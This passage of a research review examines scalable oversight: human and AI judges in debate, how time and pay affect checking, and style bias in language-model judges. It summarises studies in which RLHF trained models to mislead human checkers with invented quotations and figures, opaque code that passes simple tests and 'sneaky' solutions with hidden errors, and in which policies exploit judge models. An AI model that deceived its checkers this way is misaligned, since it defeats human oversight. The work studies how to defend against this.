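Michael and colleagues propose that judges should have to wait at least one more round after the first, and after each time they change sides. The opponent would then always have a chance to answer the argument that had just persuaded the judge. In the Pashkov debate, the judge chose to wait and was right as a result.

Eight of the 24 wrong verdicts in debates followed an early stop or a last-minute change of mind. If the rule had corrected all eight without causing new errors, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because some judges would still have missed the decisive argument and some honest debaters would still have failed to make it. An extra round also gives the dishonest side another chance to persuade a judge who was about to choose correctly.

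Nobody has compared the rule with letting judges stop when they choose, using the same judges and debaters. The 88% accuracy with three fixed rounds is higher than the 84% in Michael and colleagues' study, but the debaters, judges and questions all differed. Michael and colleagues' study suggests a limit to what the rule can do, because a quarter of the wrong verdicts in its debates involved inattentive judges, and such judges may skim a rebuttal even when the round is compulsory.

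Whether the rule reduces reliance on style depends on why the judge wanted to stop. If a confident opening had persuaded her and the rebuttal exposes a false claim in it, the extra round should help. If she follows the smoother writer in every round, she will probably reach the same verdict a little later. The rule helps less in a consultancy, because the same consultant writes the next round and an average round carried almost no information.

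Michael and colleagues, whose judges earned no extra pay for accuracy, also suggest a stronger incentive to be right. A bonus might persuade judges to read a rebuttal, whereas a rule could only ensure that it was displayed. But because confident mistakes would then reduce their pay, judges might report lower probabilities without reading any more.

Another option is to pay for a second judge instead of a second round. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, several people judged each question. Combining up to six of their verdicts, with more weight on confident ones, raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Extra judges would help most with lapses of attention, because different judges tend to miss different things, but they would help little when a persuasive style appeals to all of them.

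## Does working harder protect people from a persuasive wrong answer?

Working harder gives people only limited protection against a model that has learned to win their approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people check a model's answers before and after it was trained this way. The judges used nearly all of their time and were paid more for correct verdicts, yet they accepted far more wrong answers from the model after its training. The experiment didn't vary how hard the judges worked, so it can't show how much extra effort would have helped.

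### Before and after training for approval

In the reading task, judges saw a QuALITY question, two possible answers, the text, and a model's argument for one of the answers. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program solved a problem, and they could write and run their own tests.

Judges assessed 250 questions or problems per task, answered by two versions of a model. The first version had only learned to imitate examples, which for the reading task came from Michael and colleagues' experiment. Wen and colleagues produced the second by training the first further with reinforcement learning, using an automatic reward in place of human approval. For the reading task, they tried two rewards: one from a model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY stories, and one from a model trained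 on the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. For the programming task, a program earned a reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

The researchers hired 45 freelancers for the reading task and kept 35, dropping people with very low accuracy, especially those who blindly agreed with the model. To judge the programs, they kept 10 of 20 students, after removing those who cheated or were overly careless. Judges didn't know which version of the model they were checking and never saw the same question twice.

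| Task and reward | False positive rate, before and after | Judges' error rate, before and after | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that judges accepted as correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it only from questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase can't be due to a change in which questions the model failed. The training barely improved the model's accuracy.

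Judges might simply have become readier to say yes. If half of the answers in the reading task were correct both before and after training, the figures for errors and approval imply something else. With the first reward, judges accepted wrong answers about 22 points more often and correct answers about 10 points less often. With the second, they accepted wrong answers about 17 points more often and correct ones about 2 points more often. In both cases they became worse at telling right from wrong. (These increases are smaller than those in the table because they cover all wrong answers.)

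Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the judges in the two reading comparisons and for 90% of those who checked programs, so a few gullible people can't account for the result either.

### Where the effort went

Wen and colleagues measured judges' effort to check whether they made more mistakes after the model's training because they tried less hard. In the reading task, judges used the full three minutes with both versions of the model. On programs, they spent slightly longer after the training (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

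These measurements make laziness an unlikely explanation, but they are coarse. When all judges use the full three minutes, their times can't show whether some arguments made them want to look for longer. Even on the programs, both averages were at least 90% of the limit. The times also don't show whether a judge was searching the text for contrary evidence or rereading the argument.

We know more about how judges checked the programs. After training, the model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and a more tangled structure, so judges struggled to find errors by reading the code and relied more on tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The earlier version's program passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, but its clear structure made the error easy to find.

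This suggests how extra work can raise confidence more than accuracy. Suppose half of all programs are correct and pass every test, and each simple test independently exposes half of the wrong ones. A program that passes two tests is then 80% likely to be correct, and one that passes five is 97% likely. Now suppose training has made wrong programs better at passing simple tests, so that each test exposes only a tenth of them. The true probabilities are then 55% after two tests and 63% after five. If a judge doesn't know about this change, running five tests instead of two makes her 17 points more confident in a program that passes, but the program is only 8 points more likely to be correct. The real judges were more cautious than this hypothetical one, since the training mainly led them to call wrong programs correct with 75% confidence, not 100%.

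In the reading task, the trained model was better than the earlier version at inventing evidence. One question asked what redirecting funds could do for open-access journals. The earlier version defended the wrong answer with general claims about publishers' income. The trained version defended the same answer with invented quotations containing figures, such as a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. The judge accepted the answer and wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

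Searching the text for the invented quotation might have quickly shown that it wasn't there. Searching wouldn't have helped when the model quoted real passages selectively, because the judge would have found those words in the text. To catch selective quotation, a judge has to read what the model left out, which is hard to do in three minutes.

The increase in false positives therefore doesn't measure reliance on style. Invented statistics and selective quotations are misleading content, and removing an argument's contradictions changes more than its presentation. A program's tangled structure is closer to style, but it misled judges by making the content harder to check.

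Wen and colleagues also didn't test judges without a time limit. Enough time would probably have helped on the reading task, since Pang and colleagues' readers, who had no limit, usually found the right answer. But those readers saw no arguments, and an argument can affect how someone reads a text.

### Were hurried ratings to blame for the training?

A model can learn to mislead people even when the ratings it learns from were not hurried. Wen and colleagues trained models on a reading task with two different rewards. One was based on ratings from Chatbot Arena, whose users, they note, are anonymous and often spend very little time on a comparison, perhaps a minute. The other was based on verdicts from the judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, who had no time limit and were told to do their best. Training on the Chatbot Arena reward raised the false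 positive rate by 23.5 points, and training on the reward from the judges' verdicts raised it by 24.1.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found another problem with both rewards. The reward models were given the question, the answers and the argument, but not the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was right. The model in training was given only the beginning of each story, which GPT-4o judged too little to settle the question in 86% to 88% of cases. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that judges found hard to read.

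Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the whole story, switched to a newer model that could read that much text, and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy hardly rose above chance but, unlike in the original set-up, it didn't fall as the reward increased.

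Wen and colleagues reply that they included the flaws in the reward models on purpose, because human raters also work with limited information. The judges behind the first reading reward, for example, couldn't read the story. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help, including a tool that verified quotations, and that the original paper never mentions the missing text. They accept that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people, but doubt that this experiment shows how often ordinary training does so.

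The criticism weakens the claim about training more than the evidence about judges. People with the same time limit and the same pay accepted more of the model's wrong answers, regardless of how it came to argue as it did. Chandna and colleagues trained a model with the full stories but didn't repeat the human part of the study, so we don't know how many of that model's wrong answers judges would have accepted.

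### Making errors easier to find

The effort needed to catch an error also depends on how the answer is written. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 75 people judge solutions to school mathematics problems, with 45 seconds for each solution and no calculator or scratch paper. The researchers collected 15,983 judgments after excluding four people who did no better than chance.

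When the researchers trained a model only to get the right answer, it solved more problems, but its solutions grew long and eventually became almost unintelligible. These judges, too, took longer to label solutions correctly and were less accurate. They made nearly twice as many errors as on less heavily optimised solutions, according to a summary of the research by OpenAI, where the team worked. However, these solutions were simply hard to follow, and nobody had trained the model to persuade.

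Kirchner and colleagues then tried a different kind of training. They trained a much smaller model, the verifier, to predict whether solutions were correct. They instructed the larger model to be either "helpful" or "sneaky", and rewarded it for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role. After each round, they retrained the verifier on the new solutions so that it learned to resist the tricks that had worked before.

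By the end of training, people could check the helpful solutions as accurately as those the model had written before any of this training, and more of the solutions were correct. But the model still solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes to avoid this loss by training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution so that it is easy to check.

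The sneaky solutions also improved, with errors that were harder to spot. In one problem, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, with paint at $50 a gallon and each gallon covering 400 square feet. The solution adds up the areas correctly and explains every step, but it gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25. The flatmates therefore buy four gallons instead of three, and each pays $100 instead of $75. Nothing seems odd on a read-through, so a reader has to redo the division to see the mistake.

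In a pilot study, people's accuracy on sneaky solutions fell from round to round. The evidence is weak because only ten people took part, they had a one-minute time limit, and they judged the rounds in order over a month. Fatigue could have lowered their accuracy in later rounds, and practice could have hidden part of a real decline.

Clear writing can therefore help judges examine content. A study of style should separate fluency that makes an error easier to see from fluency that only makes the answer sound right. Kirchner and colleagues used the same 45-second limit throughout their main experiment, so they can't show whether clear solutions matter more when people have less time.

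### Pay, accountability and personal involvement

Judges may need a reason to use their time well. Kirchner and colleagues paid people for completing the work and never told them whether they were right. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for each correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for each incorrect one, so a judge who improved from 60% to 80% accuracy would have earned only 30 cents more per question. The bonus was the same before and after the training, so we can't tell what effect it had, but the false positive rate rose despite it.

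The payments for judging programs gave a stronger incentive to be right, but also an incentive to sound certain.

| Verdict | Pay if correct | Pay if incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 100% confidence | $9 | $1 |
| 75% confidence | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

A judge who tossed a coin and claimed full confidence would earn $5 on average, compared with $2 for admitting to being unsure. Claiming 100% confidence paid better than claiming 75% whenever the chance of being right was above one in six. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage judges from staying undecided, and they warn against reading the judges' stated confidence as true probabilities. Under such a scheme, higher pay could make judges more careful, more willing to claim certainty, or both. Parrish and colleagues' two-turn study instead used a stricter scheme that rewarded abstaining, and judges abstained more.

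Accountability can have a similar weakness. Kruglanski and Freund predicted that fear of being evaluated would make people less likely to settle on their first impression. But a judge who expects to justify a verdict can take the justification from a persuasive argument. The reading judges had a box for their reasons, and the one who accepted the invented statistics cited them. Asking judges for the best reason to reject the answer might work better. In Tamayo and colleagues' experiment, students who wrote reasons in favour of a headline found it more credible than those who wrote reasons against it, so effort put into supporting a claim may strengthen belief in it.

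Personal involvement helps most when the message contains what people need to judge it. Chaiken's students had every argument on the page, but a judge who faces selective quotations has to find evidence that the argument omits, and she won't know where to look just because she cares about the answer. On Petty and Cacioppo's account, she is motivated to examine the message but unable to. If she already trusts the writer and reads weak evidence charitably, studying the argument more closely could even leave her more convinced.

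A direct test would randomly assign judges to a flat fee or a large bonus for accuracy, and give each group plain and polished versions of the same arguments. If the bonus made judges examine the arguments more closely, their accuracy should rise, at least when they have enough time to check the content. If it only made them more confident, they would report higher probabilities without being right more often.

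### Choosing what to check

Effort is more likely to help if it goes into checks that a persuasive writer can't influence. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) model such checks mathematically in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. In one of their examples, a language model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser picks one requirement at random, such as a speaker's availability, and compares it with fixed records. If there are J requirements and at least one conflict, each check has at least a 1/J chance of finding a conflict, however well the model defends the schedule. The organiser accepts the claim only after enough checks have passed.

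Even in this model, more checking leads people to reject more true claims, because they make mistakes and one failed check is enough to reject a claim. Suppose each check exposes a false claim half the time, and a person wrongly fails a true claim on 5% of checks. Five checks let through at most about 3% of false claims and accept 77% of true ones. Ten checks let through about 0.1% of false claims but accept only 60% of true ones. If the person's total effort is fixed, doing ten checks also leaves less effort for each one, so the error rate per check may rise.

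Zhang and colleagues tested their approach only with language models in both roles, so the error rates of real people remain unknown. They cite experiments on how people use help from AI. In one, designing an interface to make people think for themselves, called cognitive forcing, reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations alone did. In another, explanations from a language model made fact-checkers more efficient but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. The fact-checkers saved effort by relying on the explanations they needed to check.

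## Does reasoning before the verdict make a language model less swayed by style?

Language-model judges that reason before giving a verdict usually change fewer verdicts when an experimenter adds an irrelevant cue, but they still change some. Part of the improvement may come from judging more accurately and consistently in general, which makes any cue less likely to change the verdict. There is little evidence that reasoning for longer reduces bias further.

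### Three ways to add computation

In chain-of-thought prompting, a developer asks a model to reason in writing before it answers. A reasoning model does this without that instruction because its developer trained it to. Users can often switch this reasoning off or limit its length. Developers can also sample several verdicts from the same judge and take the majority verdict.

Majority voting reduces random error, but not a bias that all the votes share. Suppose a judge's verdict varies between attempts, and the majority of nine independent attempts decides. In half of the invented cases below, the right answer is the more polished one, and in the other half the wrong answer is.

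| Question | Votes | Correct when the right answer has the polish | Correct when the wrong answer has it | Accuracy | Reliance on style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 1 | 90% | 70% | 80% | 20 points |
| Easier | 9 | 99.9% | 90% | 95% | 10 points |
| Harder | 1 | 70% | 40% | 55% | 30 points |
| Harder | 9 | 90% | 27% | 58% | 63 points |

On the easier question, the right answer gets most of the votes even when the wrong one is more polished, so voting raises accuracy and halves reliance on style. On the harder question, the more polished wrong answer gets most of the votes, and voting more than doubles reliance on style because it removes the random variation that had produced some correct verdicts. In Kenton and colleagues' study, taking eight votes per solution did not stop the critic from exploiting the judge's preference for length.

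A panel of different models can do better than a single model if their biases differ, but it doesn't help if they all prefer longer answers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences. Each model tended to rate either too high or too low, and averaging the ratings of three models brought them 35% to 37% closer to human ratings. But when Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, had 16 small models check answers to exam-style questions, panels of three added only 0.06% to accuracy.

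### What a reasoning budget limits

A language model processes its whole prompt before it writes the first word. A model judge with a budget of ten tokens has therefore processed both arguments, whereas a person with 90 seconds may never reach the second one. A small budget limits how much the model can check in writing, for example by redoing a calculation or comparing a quotation with the claim it should support. Missing some of the content is one of the two ways a deadline could make a person rely more on style. This hardly applies to a language model, although the model may still fail to use what it has processed.

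A person who runs out of time can guess, but a model that reaches its token limit may stop without giving a verdict. Laddha and colleagues could not test three of their models with a ten-token limit, because these models always reason first and used all ten tokens before giving a verdict.

The amount of reasoning a model does can also differ considerably from its token budget. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) requested limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens from several models and recorded how many they used. Claude Haiku 4.5 used 437, 575 and 620 tokens on average. GPT-5.1 used 116 to 118 at every limit, because the service converted all three limits into the same effort setting. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the lowest limit in 79% of its responses. Researchers have to measure how much of the budget a model judge uses, just as they have to time human judges, who may finish early.

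### Counting changed verdicts

Researchers usually measure style bias in language models by adding a cue to one of two answers and counting how many verdicts change. The cue may be padding, an emotional tone, an invented citation or a claim that most people prefer that answer. Claims about popularity are not part of the answer's prose, but like claimed authority, they can change without improving the answer.

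In 2023, Zheng and colleagues used language models to grade chatbots' answers in a benchmark called MT-Bench and described three biases. The models favoured answers in certain positions, longer answers and answers they had written themselves. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) extended the list to twelve with a benchmark called CALM, which measures robustness, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the researchers add a cue. For the tests of length and tone, GPT-4-Turbo wrote two answers to each question that reached the right result, one less clearly than the other, and then added padding or emotional language.

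Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, corrected several weaknesses in this method. CALM's data always show the better answer first, so a judge that simply prefers the first answer looks accurate. CALM also pads only the worse answer, so a judge that dislikes padding looks unbiased. Lukassen and colleagues shuffled the order and padded the better answers as well. They also sent each original prompt twice, because a judge may change its verdict when nothing in the prompt has changed. Their measure subtracts these chance changes:

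excess = share of verdicts that change with the cue − share that change on repetition

If a citation changes 20 of 100 verdicts and plain repetition changes 8, the excess is 12. The researchers call this a bias only if they can be confident that the excess is above 5 in 100.

Lukassen and colleagues tested seven ordinary language-model judges, which wrote a short explanation before each verdict, and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each answer without writing any text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered the accuracy of a typical decision model from 99% to 42%. The decision models were more biased than the ordinary judges released in 2026. This fits the idea that reasoning helps, but most decision models are language models retrained to give probabilities, so reasoning is not the only difference. The decision models were also more consistent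 than the 2026 judges when given the same prompt twice, so their errors were mostly not random and voting would do little to correct them.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

A cleaner comparison switches reasoning on and off in the same model. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* with three small Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The models judged pairs of answers from the RewardBench benchmark and saw each pair in both orders. The table shows the largest model's accuracy, averaged over four categories of question, and the computation it needed relative to judging without reasoning.

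| Method | Accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 79.1% | 1.0 |
| No reasoning, several verdicts combined | 80.0% | 3.0 |
| No reasoning, seven examples with correct verdicts | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Reasoning | 89.7% | 1.8 |

Reasoning helped most on reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 77% to 96%, and on hard chat questions, where it rose from 60% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary chat rose only from 95% to 96%. On safety questions, reasoning raised accuracy from 84% to 88%, while a detailed list of criteria without reasoning raised it to 95%. The smallest model stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety questions with or without reasoning, so reasoning didn't make up for its weakness as a judge.

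Jayarao and colleagues then used 1,000 samples to test how often the largest model kept its verdict when they added a cue or swapped the answers.

| Change | Verdicts kept without reasoning | Verdicts kept with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Answers swap places | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Claim that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Label naming a known model or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |
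| Note about the assistant's demographic group | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Irrelevant note about the assistant | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Padding on the worse answer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

With reasoning, each cue changed fewer verdicts on average, though not in every category of question. On both kinds of chat question, labels naming the author changed slightly more verdicts with reasoning than without it. Padding was still the strongest cue, changing about one verdict in six even with reasoning.

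Jayarao and colleagues did not report how often the judge changed its verdict when asked the same question again, so some of the improvement may come from the judge being more consistent in general. The irrelevant note is a rough substitute for that test. On hard chat questions, padding changed 41% of verdicts without reasoning and 28% with it, while the irrelevant note changed 16% and 11%. By this estimate, about 5 of the 12 points of improvement come from greater consistency and the other 7 from a weaker effect of length. The estimate is rough because the padding test used only questions with verifiable answers.

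Larger models show a similar pattern. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports that the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini were less susceptible to various biases than comparable models that do not reason. Length and position still strongly affected judges across the study, and accurate judges were not always robust.

### Popularity, authority and order

Reasoning protects judges against some cues better than others. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) compared two reasoning models with related models that do not reason. They paired DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and R1-70b, which is derived from Llama 3.3, with the original Llama. The models judged four sets of answers that people had ranked by preference and four sets of factual exam questions. The researchers tried to sway them toward a wrong answer by falsely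 claiming that most people supported it or by backing it with an authoritative reference. The table shows how much each cue changed accuracy on average, in percentage points.

| Cue and type of question | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 (reasons) | Llama 3.3 | R1-70b (reasons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity, preference | −33 | −21 | −37 | −28 |
| Popularity, factual | −3 | −2 | +1 | −3 |
| Authority, preference | 0 | +3 | −1 | +3 |
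| Authority, factual | −22 | −11 | −14 | −20 |

On preference questions, where claimed popularity mattered most, both reasoning models lost less accuracy than the models they were paired with, although Wang and colleagues write that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to such claims. Both still lost a lot, and GPT-4o lost only 7 points without reasoning, so the choice of model may matter more than whether it reasons. The results for authority on factual questions are mixed. DeepSeek-R1 lost half as much accuracy as V3, but R1-70b did worse than Llama in three of the four subjects.

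Claims about popularity mattered on questions of preference, and claims of authority mattered on questions of fact. This is partly reasonable. If the better answer is the one people preferred, a true claim about what most people prefer is good evidence, and an expert's opinion is good evidence about chemistry. Some of what these tests count as bias is therefore trust in a false claim, and a judge can't always discover by reasoning that a claim is false. It can work out a chemistry problem, but it can't survey people to check what most of them prefer.

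Small differences in these results mean little, because R1-70b's accuracy on the maths questions differed by 20 percentage points between two measurements taken without any cue. It was 37% before Wang and colleagues added a claim about popularity and 57% before they added an authoritative reference.

They also varied the order of the answers. DeepSeek-V3 was about 35 points more accurate on preference questions when the right answer came second than when it came first. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 11 points. If reasoning explains the smaller difference, it weakened the preference for the second answer without removing it.

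### One model with several budgets

Switching reasoning on is a bigger change than extending it, so a study of budgets should also compare short reasoning with long. Kraishan did this with 30 management decisions, each in a neutral version and one designed to trigger a bias such as anchoring or framing. Bias was the distance a model's choice moved between the two versions, as a fraction of the answer scale. Across four model families, the reasoning models were slightly more biased than their non-reasoning counterparts (by 0.03, 95% interval −0.01 to 0.07).

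No model became reliably less biased as it reasoned for longer. The best evidence comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model whose reasoning grew with the limit. Its bias stayed flat from no reasoning to about 800 tokens of reasoning. A rough calculation from the reported statistics suggests that its bias could have fallen by at most about 0.03, compared with an average bias of between 0.24 and 0.30 in the other families.

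These results do not apply directly to style, because the models chose between courses of action and read no competing arguments. Four of the six biases also tended to run in the opposite direction from the human ones. Anchoring was the exception, and it persisted at the highest amounts of reasoning. Extra time also did not weaken anchoring in Röseler and colleagues' experiments with people.

The study by Jayarao and colleagues therefore comes closer to the question about style, but it only compares reasoning switched on with reasoning switched off. A direct test would give one judge several reasoning budgets, add the same padding first to the right answer and then to the wrong one, and repeat each prompt to measure chance variation. It would also need to record how many tokens the judge used.

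### When there is something to check

Reasoning improves accuracy most when the judge has to work something out. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three Qwen3 models on three benchmarks with reasoning switched on and off. Relative to the extra computation, accuracy improved most in mathematics and coding. On safety and knowledge questions, reasoning made little difference or even lowered accuracy. In the cases they examined, reasoning added little when the right choice was apparent on the surface, and did harm when the judge brought in irrelevant considerations.

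Whether reasoning helps a judge depends less on the subject than on what the judge still has to do. Laddha and colleagues tested the same 13 models with budgets of 10 and 8,192 tokens. On maths questions, 8 of the models did better with the short budget. The judges were given the correct answer, so on most of these questions they only had to check whether two results matched. On general questions, 8 of the 13 did better with the long budget, which raised one model's accuracy from 71% to 95% on questions about which noun a pronoun refers to. The prompts also differed, because the short-budget prompt told judges to look only at the final answer.

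When Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave ten judges the correct answers to 600 difficult questions, accuracy at low and medium reasoning effort differed by an average of only 0.1 points. Changing the effort reversed 13.5% of verdicts on the 47 most ambiguous items, but accuracy on those items also barely changed because the reversals roughly cancelled out. For most items, Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated a verdict as correct if at least 90% of the judges' settings agreed on it, so an error that nearly all of them shared would have counted as correct.

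When models grade mathematical proofs, the effect of a larger reasoning budget depends on the model. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that the open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the reference grades 72% of the time at minimal effort and 84% at the highest effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 84% when its reasoning grew from about 2,400 tokens to 10,400, which quadrupled the cost.

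None of these four studies measured whether style influenced the verdicts. They suggest that reasoning is most likely to help when checking can show that a polished answer is wrong. When the choice between two answers is only a matter of taste, calculation can't settle it, and longer reasoning may just produce more reasons for preferring either one.

### How reasoning can go wrong

A judge model can start with a correct assessment and still reach a wrong verdict after further reasoning. Wang and colleagues read some of the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and R1-70b wrote after being told, falsely, that a majority preferred one answer. The models first assessed the answers independently, then noted the conflict with the supposed majority and revised their criteria to fit its choice. On one chemistry question, DeepSeek-R1 switched from a correct answer to one with an authoritative reference. These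 are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

Judges may also mistake signs of deliberation for quality. When Wang and colleagues separated two answers with a phrase that suggested someone was pausing to think, DeepSeek models became more likely to choose the second. They attribute this to training on texts in which the conclusion follows the reasoning, so whatever comes after a pause looks like a conclusion. DeepSeek-V3 behaved much like R1, however, so the weakness can't come only from reasoning before the verdict. It may come from training data the two models share.

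Longer reasoning also gives a judge more chances to make mistakes. In *BiasTrace* (2026), reasoning that the researchers classed as overthinking averaged 885 tokens, compared with 378 for the rest. Both overthinking and length predicted biased outputs from Qwen3 models. The link may not be causal, since a confusing question could lead to both long reasoning and a biased answer. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), models judged how well AI agents had carried out tasks on a computer. More reasoning effort generally made two of the models worse at judging whether the steps of a task were feasible, because they overestimated feasibility. Some models also did better with no reasoning than with a little, perhaps because a low setting cuts the reasoning off before it is finished.

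The content of a judge's reasoning may matter more than its length. Wang and colleagues tested three ways to reduce the influence of false claims that an answer was popular. On one of their preference sets, the five models averaged 47% accuracy when the false claim was present. Asking the models to reflect on whether they were biased raised accuracy to 57%, warning them about specific cues raised it to 66%, and showing them examples of judges ignoring such claims raised it to 74%. On chemistry questions, however, general reflection helped most. Developers can warn a judge only about cues they already know, which is a reason to keep the general instruction as well.

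A targeted instruction can have little effect. Kraishan asked models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, and anchoring fell on all five items that tested for it. But it fell by only 0.015 from an average of 0.163, which just missed statistical significance.

### Cues that the stated reasons leave out

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested whether a judge's stated reasons reveal its reliance on style. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. In each pair, they labelled one text as new and the other as old, or attributed the texts to different kinds of author, and then swapped the labels.

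GPT-4o chose the first answer to an everyday question 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the other was labelled 1950, but 42% of the time when the labels were reversed, a 30-point reliance on the date. Gemini's reliance was 16 points. GPT-4o also favoured answers labelled as written by an expert over those labelled as coming from an unknown source, by 18 points. Gemini favoured stories labelled as written by a human over those labelled as written by a language model, by 22 points. Many of the other differences were between 3 and 7 points, which could easily be due to chance with 100 pairs.

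Neither judge mentioned a label in any of its reasons, not even an old date, which might be a fair reason to doubt a factual answer. The judges explained their verdicts by clarity, completeness and other qualities of the text.

The judges had to output the verdict before the reason. A language model writes in order, so the reason could not have affected the verdict, and the experiment doesn't test whether reasoning first would have reduced the influence of the labels. It does show that a plausible explanation is not evidence that the verdict was unaffected by a cue. Reasoning written before an answer can also leave out a cue that affected it. Kraishan cites a study in which hints in the prompt changed reasoning models' answers, but the models' written reasoning included those hints in only a minority of cases. Swapping the cue and counting changed verdicts is therefore a better test of its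 influence than reading the reasons.

### Training against a reasoning judge

Small biases matter more when the verdict is a reward, because the model being trained can learn to exploit them. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes two judges made from the same Qwen3 model, one trained on examples of a stronger judge's low-effort reasoning and the other on examples of its medium-effort reasoning. Researchers then trained other models using one judge or the other to provide the reward. The models reached high rewards sooner with the low-effort judge, but the stronger judge's assessments showed that they had also exploited the low-effort judge's weaknesses more severely.

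This suggests that extra reasoning can make a judge harder to exploit even when it helps little on an ordinary test. However, the experiment did not isolate style, and the medium-effort judge may simply have been more accurate. The stronger judge was also a language model, so if it too preferred longer answers, for example, its assessments would not have shown that the trained models were exploiting that preference.

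## Does more reasoning help a language model that judges debates?

There is no good evidence yet that more reasoning helps a language model judge debates. In the main test, reasoning lowered judges' accuracy or made no significant difference, but the judges were older models that had not been trained to reason at length. Experiments from 2026 used much stronger judges but did not vary how much they could reason. They do show when a judge's own reasoning helps it use a debate and when it hinders it.

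### Answering at once or reasoning first

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) made copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debate each other on questions from nine datasets. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B. In three datasets, including QuALITY, only the debaters could read the article that contained the answer. In the other six, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debates had three rounds, with up to 150 words per turn.

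The standard prompt told judges to state only their answer. A comparison prompt told them to explain their reasoning first and to consider the strengths and weaknesses of the debaters' arguments. The charts in the appendix show that reasoning first did not consistently help judges and sometimes made them worse.

Kenton and colleagues found this surprising and suggest that a weak judge that writes its own reasoning disregards the better reasoning in the transcript. If so, reasoning should reduce the judge's accuracy more in debates than when it answers a question alone, with no transcript to disregard. A judge that simply reasons badly would lose accuracy in both cases.

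Judges were also no more accurate after three rounds of debate than after one, and showing them six worked examples made no significant difference.

The judges' mistakes suggest that better reasoning could still have helped. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest judge, had got wrong. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge didn't use the objection. The other 12 debates were about questions designed to tempt models into repeating common falsehoods. Six of those questions were ambiguous, and in two debates the judge was inattentive and let the dishonest debater draw its attention to only part of the question.

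These results may not apply to judges trained to reason, because prompting a model to write out its thoughts doesn't make it good at checking them. In Jayarao and colleagues' tests, switching on reasoning helped a model smaller than Gemma 7B compare pairs of answers, so small size doesn't always prevent reasoning from helping. But that model wasn't tested on debates, so the result doesn't show whether a judge trained to reason would make better use of an opponent's objection.

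### Weak judges with newer models

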